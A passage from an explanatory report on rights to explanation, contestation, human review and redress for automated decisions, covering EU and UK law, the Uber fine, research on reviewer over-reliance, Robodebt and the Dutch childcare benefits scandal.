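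Case workers are expensive, and critics of a right to explanation object that nobody demands this much of human decision-makers. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company has to explain about an automated assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in an Austrian court, arguing that trade secret protection meant it didn't have to tell her more. In October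 2019, that court found that the agency had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

CK still did not get a proper explanation. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it had sent her a score that suggested very good credit, the opposite of what the phone company had been told. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision too, and a Vienna court asked the EU court what the law required.

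The Vienna court had already consulted an expert, who thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation against them.

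The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. A company that makes such a decision must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Sending a complex formula or describing every step doesn't meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

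The word "actually" mattered to CK because, if the agency had made two assessments, it had to explain the one that lost her the contract, not just the favorable one it had sent her.

The judgment largely settled an academic dispute over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Darapaneni and colleagues trace the dispute to 2017, when Goodman and Flaxman argued that the regulation contained such a right and Wachter and colleagues disagreed.

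The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation could leave the phone company's mistake in the loan example hidden. The Court partly addressed this by pointing to a separate right, in the same article of the GDPR, to see one's personal data and check that they are correct. Anyone challenging a score therefore has reason to ask for both the explanation and the data.

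CK herself was still waiting to benefit from the right more than five years after a court had found in her favour, because the Vienna court had yet to apply the judgment to her case.

### The AI Act and consumer credit

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for people affected by most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the July amendment left this wording unchanged.

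The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, though the Court of Justice interprets "decision" broadly enough to include some credit scores. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such limit. A benefits claimant could use it even if an investigator had carefully studied her file, and the office would have to explain what role the fraud tool had played in the decision.

When people can start to use Article 86 is less clear. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't on the amended list of exceptions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. Until then, a deployer can argue that the right exists but doesn't yet cover any system.

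Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski argues that this excludes credit scoring, because the revised Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to explanation. The directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Under the directive, a consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision if automated processing played any part in the credit assessment.

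Górski doubts that such rights will achieve much if lenders respond with technical explanations. He calls the likely result a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies by sending information that the consumer can't use. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) illustrates a related limit, since it treats an explanation as faithful if it correctly shows how a model works, even if the model discriminates.

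Górski also wants lenders to justify their decisions with reasons that the law accepts. The directive restricts credit assessments to relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. A lender that scored people partly on their online friends could easily show that the friends accounted for 12 per cent of a refusal, but would find it much harder to explain why friends count as financial information. A lender could also write a plausible justification for a decision that its model reached on other grounds, so a reviewer would need to see the technical explanation too.

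### Four models of contestation

The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but says very little about how the process should work. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban compare laws of this kind in two respects. A law can prescribe detailed steps or set a general standard and leave the organisation to design the process. It can also guarantee only a procedure, or give the person substantive rights as well. This produces four models, which might look like this for the loan:

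| | Procedure only | Procedure and substantive rights |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | The bank must answer within 30 days but may uphold any refusal | The bank must answer within 30 days and reverse any refusal that resulted from a wrong record |
| General standard | The bank must offer a suitable way to object | The bank must offer a suitable way to object and must not refuse people unfairly |

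The GDPR's right to contest is closest to a general standard that guarantees only procedure. American law on disputed credit card bills is closer to a set of specific rules that also give substantive protection. The card company must investigate within fixed deadlines and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

Detailed rules suit the phone company's mistake, because a clerk with a bank statement can settle it in minutes. They suit Behm's case less well, because deciding whether a personality test unfairly excludes people with bipolar disorder takes expertise and argument, and a 30-day deadline might mainly encourage employers to say no quickly.

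### Who appeals

Most people who could appeal a decision don't. Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that cover older and disabled Americans, sometimes refuse to approve treatment in advance. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals in 2023. The insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The figures don't separate decisions made by software from those made by staff.

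People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the high success rate of appeals doesn't show that most refusals were wrong. But out of 1,000 refusals, about 120 would lead to an appeal, and nearly 100 of those appeals would lead to a better outcome. If only one in ten of the other 880 refusals was also wrong, 88 people would go without treatment they should have had, almost as many as the appeals helped.

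People who appeal may also be wealthier than those who don't. In 2017 the Chicago Tribune investigated property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor used computer models to value homes. Owners in wealthier areas appealed more often than owners in poorer ones, and the appeals made an already unequal tax burden more unequal. A bank that waits for complaints could have the same problem. If the phone company misreported a whole batch of bills, the bank can use the first successful challenge to find the other affected applicants itself.

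## Human review of automated decisions

An appeal helps only those who know about a decision and have the energy to fight it. An organisation can instead have a person check every case before the decision takes effect. Laws on automated decisions rely heavily on this safeguard, and also on a weaker version in which a person reviews a case only if someone asks.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer is useful only if she sometimes correctly disagrees with the software. A benefits investigator can phone the employer of a claimant with irregular hours and confirm that the claimant declared all her earnings. An investigator who sees only the score and the figures behind it has little basis for disagreeing.

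She also needs authority to clear the flag herself. If she has to persuade a manager each time, she will probably save her arguments for the most obvious mistakes. She needs time just as much. With 60 flagged files and an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes per file, which is hardly enough to reach a payroll department. And she needs to know how often the tool is wrong. Someone who has heard that four flags in ten are mistaken will read a file differently from someone who has heard that the tool is state of the art.

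An investigator's freedom to disagree with an automated system is hard to write into a job description. If the office requires a written justification for clearing a flag but not for upholding one, upholding is quicker and safer for her, whatever the file contains. If she clears a fraudster, her name is on the file and she may take the blame for a system she didn't choose, whereas nobody discovers her mistake if she upholds a flag against an innocent person who never appeals.

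The EU's AI Act addresses part of this for high-risk systems, though these duties don't apply until December 2027. Providers must design a system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it sets no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so the 60-file day is not obviously a breach.

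### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects, although the word "right" suggests that a person has to invoke it.

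It has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, which the CJEU reads as including the same three rights. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

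When the benefits office's software stops a payment with no human involved, the office needs a law that authorises automatic suspensions, because it has no contract with the claimant and could hardly claim that someone who needs the money for rent had freely consented. The GDPR's preamble mentions that such a law may cover fraud monitoring. Without such a law, the suspension is unlawful even if the claimant did commit fraud.

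The office could avoid the prohibition by having an investigator decide before the money stops. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

### When the score is the decision

Many organisations buy scores from another company and leave the final decision to their own staff. *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, decided whether Article 22 applies to the company that produces the score, in this case the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as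 trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. An employee at the lender had made the final choice, so on a narrow reading of "decision", SCHUFA had only done preparatory work.

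The CJEU rejected that reading. Article 22 applies to decisions that are taken solely by automated means and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is already a decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

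The Court also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. Under the narrow reading, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

How far the judgment extends depends on the facts of each case. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out that the Court relied on the German court's description of the score's strong influence. A lender that approves half of its low-scoring applicants after reviewing their circumstances is probably outside the rule. The judgment sets no threshold between refusing half of such applicants and refusing almost all of them. To show that its staff really decide, an organisation would therefore have to record how often they depart from the score, and why.

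### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that blocked drivers' accounts, causing them to lose work. The fine is the largest so far for breaching Article 22.

The case began in France, where 171 drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for not informing drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

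The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings behind the latest fine, which concerns conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Deactivated drivers could not earn money through Uber. The Dutch authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed, but no court has given a final judgment.

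Sterling reported in the Reuters story *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours, were usually brief and that drivers could dispute them. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

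If Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the most serious finding is wrong. Uber's other points are weaker. A brief suspension without human involvement is still an automated decision, and it may well significantly affect a driver who lives on each week's fares. The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The fine reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts this one at about 1.85 per cent.

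Legally, this was one of the easier cases, because the authority found no human involvement at all and so didn't have to decide how thorough a review must be. It had addressed that question in draft guidance in March 2025, proposing that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it. A review that depends on a request can't help people who don't know they can ask for one. In a survey the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land.

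### British safeguards and the duty to inquire

Britain has moved away from the EU's prohibition on significant decisions that are solely automated. Since 5 February 2026, its own version of the GDPR has generally permitted them as long as the organisation provides safeguards, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Article 22C lists the safeguards, which include notice and a right to human intervention.

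Article 22C would therefore let the benefits office stop a payment before offering human review, provided the tool used no sensitive data and no other law prevented it. The change matters because few people request a review. American Medicare Advantage patients appealed only about 12 per cent of the time in 2023. If claimants requested reviews at the same rate, only 18 of the 150 people the tool wrongly flagged would get one.

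Huq (2026) notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the Article 22C safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if software materially influenced it. If the office added a competent investigator, it would no longer have these duties. The claimant would gain an initial human review of unknown quality but lose her statutory right to a second review.

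Huq argues that an older rule of English public law can fill part of the gap. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with schools open to all, but after an election the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary judged the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

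The courts found his order unlawful. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on a software recommendation needs information about the individual case, and that she or her office must also make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. An office that stopped payments because the software flagged a case, without ever asking how many flags were wrong, would resemble the minister who never asked whether the council could manage without the teachers.

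The duty is modest, however, because the authority decides how far to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. An office that asked the provider for test results and received plausible ones might satisfy a judge, even if an independent test would have been much better. Huq cites Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, who doubts that this standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more important information about that system becomes. Under either standard, the duty binds only public authorities, so an applicant refused by a bank can't invoke it.

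### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own changes in November 2025, in a "digital omnibus" on data protection, separate from the amendments that delayed the AI Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would change Article 22 in two ways. It would turn a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision instead.

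The second change would probably matter more. At present, a bank that automates loan refusals has to explain why it can't use staff, and "staff cost more" is a weak answer. The proposal would remove that requirement. Uber could have argued that automatic suspensions were necessary to perform its contracts with drivers, although it would still have had to meet the conditions on safeguards and information. The benefits office would gain little, because it has no contract with claimants.

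The EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition and asked for a clearer rule on contracts. The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, also seem to have moved towards keeping the prohibition. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change to Article 22's structure. The preamble to a later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but also stated that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could have taken.

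The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. Negotiations can't begin until it does. The current Article 22 applies until the institutions adopt a new text.

### What a fairly good review changes

All these rules assume that a reviewer will catch a worthwhile share of the software's mistakes. The benefits office's improved tool flags 375 of 2,000 claimants, and 150 of those flags are wrong. Suppose investigators review every flag before any payment stops, and they clear 30 per cent of the wrong flags and, by mistake, 8 per cent of the right ones.

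| | Tool alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| People still flagged | 375 | 312 |
| Rightly flagged | 225 | 207 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 105 |
| Precision | 60% | 66% |
| Fraudulent claims missed, out of 300 | 75 | 93 |

These investigators do exercise judgement. They are nearly four times as likely to clear an innocent person as a guilty one, and their review reduces total errors from 225 to 198. It may have saved a month's rent for each of the 45 innocent people they clear. Yet 105 innocent people still lose their payments, and an investigator has now signed each of those decisions. To raise precision to 80 per cent without letting through more fraud than they do now, the investigators would have to clear 99 of the 150 people wrongly flagged, about two-thirds.

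It matters a great deal whether the review happens before or after payments stop. If payments stop automatically and the investigators open the files two weeks later, all 150 people lose two weeks of payments. The review then shortens the harm for 45 of them but cannot prevent it.

Review does not necessarily make the errors fairer either. The tool wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 50 in group B. If investigators clear 30 per cent of them in each group, 70 and 35 remain, and an innocent person in A is still 2.25 times as likely to end up flagged as one in B. If investigators are more sceptical of claimants from A, and clear 20 per cent of the wrong flags in A and 40 per cent in B, the ratio rises to 3.

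An outsider would find it hard to judge this review from the office's statistics, because the agreement rate means little without a separate estimate of how often the tool is right. The investigators uphold 83 per cent of flags. Perfect investigators would uphold only 60 per cent, the share that are correct, so the higher rate suggests deference. If 90 per cent of the tool's flags were correct, perfect investigators would uphold 90 per cent, and anyone who saw only that rate would be even more likely to mistake their work for a token review.

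### How reviewers perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. These policies restrict solely automated decisions, stress that officials keep their discretion, or require human involvement to be meaningful. Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm because they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and for agencies and vendors to shift responsibility to front-line staff.

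An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first half of that conclusion. Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the participants' own biases still affected them. Interviews showed that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

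Wilson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study in which 528 participants chose between job candidates. Without advice from the simulated software, or with advice that favoured no race, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time in some conditions. Nobody's job depended on these choices, and people may take more care when someone's does.

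Research on real decisions has produced more encouraging results. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused wrong scores to be displayed for some families, and the researchers later calculated what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

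These findings conflict less than they seem to, because reviewers are better placed to catch a wrong fact in one file than a pattern across a thousand files. The hotline staff heard what the caller had to say, which gave them information that the score did not contain. A family with a wrong score might sound much safer or more troubled than the score suggested. Discrimination is harder to notice because each biased recommendation can look reasonable by itself. A recruiter who sees a rejected woman with an average CV cannot know that the software would have accepted a man with the same CV. An audit of many files can find such a pattern.

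A randomized trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives another reason to keep people involved. The judge saw a risk assessment tool's recommendation before deciding in some randomly chosen cases but not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) reports that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that decisions by the tool alone would have been worse than the judge's.

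Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the software at the task, and to worsen them when the software was better. Most of these experiments predate current models, which outperform people at more tasks, so the second situation is probably more common now. A reviewer may still owe an affected person a hearing in such cases, but an organisation shouldn't assume that the review makes decisions more accurate.

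### Testing the reviewers

The way a review is organised can affect how much people over-rely on the software. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by having them decide before seeing the software's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which may be why few employers would choose them unprompted.

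The benefits office could ask investigators to record a provisional view before they see the score, and require a written reason for upholding a flag as well as for clearing one. To find out whether this helps, it could put 50 closed cases of people it knows to be innocent into the queue, without risk to their payments. If investigators cleared 15 of them, the office would estimate that they catch 30 per cent of wrong flags, with a plausible range of about 19 to 44 per cent. The office should also include some proven fraud cases, because an investigator who cleared everybody would otherwise get a perfect result.

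Green would require something like this before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. These requirements would slow adoption and cost money, and small offices might struggle to run a convincing test. Because many offices buy the same tool, they could share a test, but each would still have to check that its investigators had as much time per file as those in the test.

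## Correcting and compensating wrong decisions

Even a fairly good review leaves some innocent people without their money. The benefits office still owes them something, and it is not obvious what.

### Five forms of redress

Suppose the office admits that it wrongly stopped the claimant's payments for two months, and that she paid €90 in late-rent charges as a result.

| Form | What the office does | What this repairs |
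|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Restores her claim and pays the two missing months | She gets what the law already entitled her to |
| Compensation | Pays the €90, and perhaps something for distress | The losses that followed from the error |
| Apology | Tells her, and anyone it had informed, that she did nothing wrong | The accusation of fraud |
| Sanction | Disciplines the manager who allowed suspensions before review | Nothing she lost, but the wrong now has a cost for someone else |
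| Change to the system | Stops suspending payments before review | The risk that it happens again |

Reversing a wrong decision about a benefits claimant, compensating her and apologising to her are corrective justice in the strict sense, because they repair the wrong done to her. Sanctions serve accountability instead. Victims often want them too, perhaps because an institution that pays compensation but punishes nobody does not seem to think it did anything wrong. Changing the system mostly helps other people, though it also helps the claimant if she is still on benefits and the automated tool could flag her again.

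A settlement can combine compensation with changes to a company's practices. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which alleged that the company's software automatically rejected female applicants aged 55 or older and male applicants aged 60 or older. The company also had to train staff, adopt an anti-discrimination policy and accept continued monitoring (Rana, 2026, *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*). The case involved more than 200 qualified applicants, none of whom got the job, so the payment averages less than $1,825 each.

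### Why single complaints miss repeated errors

The office's tool wrongly flags 150 people. If 10 per cent of them appeal and 60 per cent of the appeals succeed, the office corrects nine decisions and leaves 141 wrong. Even if all 150 appealed, 60 would lose at the same success rate.

Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so one fault can harm many people, but their cases can also be corrected together once the fault is found. Suppose 90 of the 150 wrong flags have the same cause, a rule that treats irregular earnings as undeclared income. An office that learned this from one appeal could search its log for the other 89 people and correct all 90 flags, ten times as many as the appeals did.

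An agency has little reason to compensate everyone affected by a wrong decision rule unless someone makes it. If nine of 90 affected people complain, paying only those nine is cheaper, and an agency that expects to lose a case can settle before a judge makes a ruling that would apply to the rest. The two largest scandals over automated benefit decisions went on for years after individual victims or officials had pointed out what was wrong.

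### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, a government scheme later known as Robodebt compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the software often spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

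Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman works for the first half of the year, earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$600 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 per fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$150. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

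Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same earnings all year, but the wrong one for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need the benefit for part of a year. To disprove the debt, they had to produce payslips that were sometimes several years old.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average was not enough to establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Tribunal decisions at that level were not published, so other recipients could not cite them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court little to decide. A second challenger, Deanna Amato, also had her debt withdrawn, but she was still claiming interest on a tax refund the government had seized. In November 2019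 the government conceded her case and accepted that the demand had had no valid basis.

The scale of robodebt became clear in a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government began refunding the money in 2020 and paid another A$112 million under the settlement, an average of less than A$300 per person.

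In 2023 a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging before the scheme began. The 2021 settlement had not taken this evidence into account, so the claimants' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, 2026, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*). It was the country's largest class action settlement until a court approved a A$750 million settlement with Toyota five months later (Neilson, 2026, *Record Toyota settlement comes with fresh warning over class action deeds*).

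SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful demands and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that amount, so most of it seems to be money that the government had no right to claim.

The new payments would normally have counted as income, which could have reduced the recipients' current benefits. In September, Parliament passed a law to prevent this and make the payments tax-free (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). At the time, the government expected to pay victims before the end of the year.

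### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can get a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the amount later. From 2013, a model trained on earlier files scored applications by their risk of being incorrect, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant was a Dutch national, and that using it was discriminatory.

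How much a flag could harm a parent depended on a separate rule. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and she had to pay €2,000. If she could prove that she had paid only €1,500, a proportionate rule would have reduced her benefit somewhat. But the tax authority took the law to mean that a parent who hadn't paid the full cost was entitled to nothing, so she would have had to repay all €10,000 because of a missing €500. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this interpretation for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

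The model selected parents for scrutiny, and the recovery rule set how much they had to repay for a small irregularity. Under a milder rule, a wrongly flagged parent would have faced some tiresome paperwork. Removing only the model would have helped much less, because the authority also found parents by other means. In one well-known operation, it stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents at once because they used the same childminding agency. Some recoveries also took place before the model existed.

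The authority's method of collecting debts then made them grow. It deducted what a parent supposedly owed from her other benefits, such as those for rent and health insurance. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that a court described recoveries from one family over eight years as having a snowball effect. The authority also recorded some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could prevent them from getting a personal repayment plan.

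### The Dutch repair scheme

A parent first applies for recognition as a victim. If recognised, she gets at least €30,000, help with debts and support from her municipality. There are separate payments for children and for people wrongly labelled grossly negligent. If her losses exceeded the standard payments, she can claim compensation for her actual damage.

About 70,000 people have applied and the government has recognised 44,000 of them. The budget is approaching €12 billion, as NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported in October 2026. That is about €270,000 per recognised parent, though the budget also pays for the children's scheme, the debts, municipal support and administration.

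Most of the remaining delay is in compensating parents for actual damage. About 16,000 parents are waiting for a decision, and in mid-August the agency was working on only 2,770 of their claims, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), a summary of two Council of State rulings of 2 December. Parents had three routes, and in late September the government added a fourth, which calculates each loss exactly instead of using fixed amounts. How it will work is still unclear. One route, run by a foundation, handles about 300 claims a month but must handle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Parents on this route were waiting 180 days before anyone took up their claim, according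 to a newspaper report cited in Moinat's parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

Dutch courts can normally make an agency pay a penalty for each day it is late, but the Council of State has suspended these penalties for first decisions on actual damage until 3 June 2027. The Council thinks they would not make the agency decide faster and would even be counterproductive. Two lower courts disagreed and kept imposing them over the summer, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026). One argued that parents would otherwise lack effective legal protection. The Council concedes this point, which is why the suspension is temporary. For now, a court will give the agency two weeks to decide, which the Council knows is unrealistic, and nothing happens if the agency takes longer.

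Paying everyone a standard sum was meant to spare victims another long investigation, but it also made it expensive to wrongly recognise someone as a victim. The newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments. If they are right, nearly half of the recognised parents were not victims, and the payments to them cost at least €600 million. Senior officials and ministers had ignored internal warnings about this, and real victims waited longer as a result. The ministry will not ask for the money back. That is probably wise, since reclaiming money from parents who had relied on an official decision would resemble the original recoveries.

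Some victims still can't find out what the agency recorded about them. One woman applied for the payment for parents wrongly labelled as grossly negligent, and the agency replied that it had found no sign of such a label in its systems. In November the Council of State held that this answer is not enough (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie*, 2026). If the agency finds no record of any repayment plan, it must at least explain which systems it searched and how. Without this requirement, an agency would benefit from having kept poor records.

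### Who found the errors and who answered for them

In both countries, people inside the government knew of problems early. Australian officials had heard the lawyers' doubts before Robodebt started. In the Netherlands, the official Sandra Palmen warned her superiors in 2017 that the tax authority was treating parents unlawfully, but they did not act. She is now the state secretary in charge of the repair scheme. Pressure from outside forced a change. In Australia it came from recipients, campaigners and legal aid lawyers, and in the Netherlands from parents and their lawyer, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament. The Dutch data protection authority's findings on the model came only after the scandal had broken.

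Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years before the government conceded, and refunds began within months. Dutch parents had faced all-or-nothing recoveries for well over a decade when the Council of State changed its mind, and seven years later thousands are still waiting for compensation. Australia could act faster partly because income averaging was an invalid basis for every debt that relied on it. The government could refund them all without examining anyone's earnings, even though some of these people may have been overpaid. The Dutch scheme tries to work out what each family lost, including homes, jobs and relationships. Australia made little attempt to do this, and for most victims the additional compensation is small.

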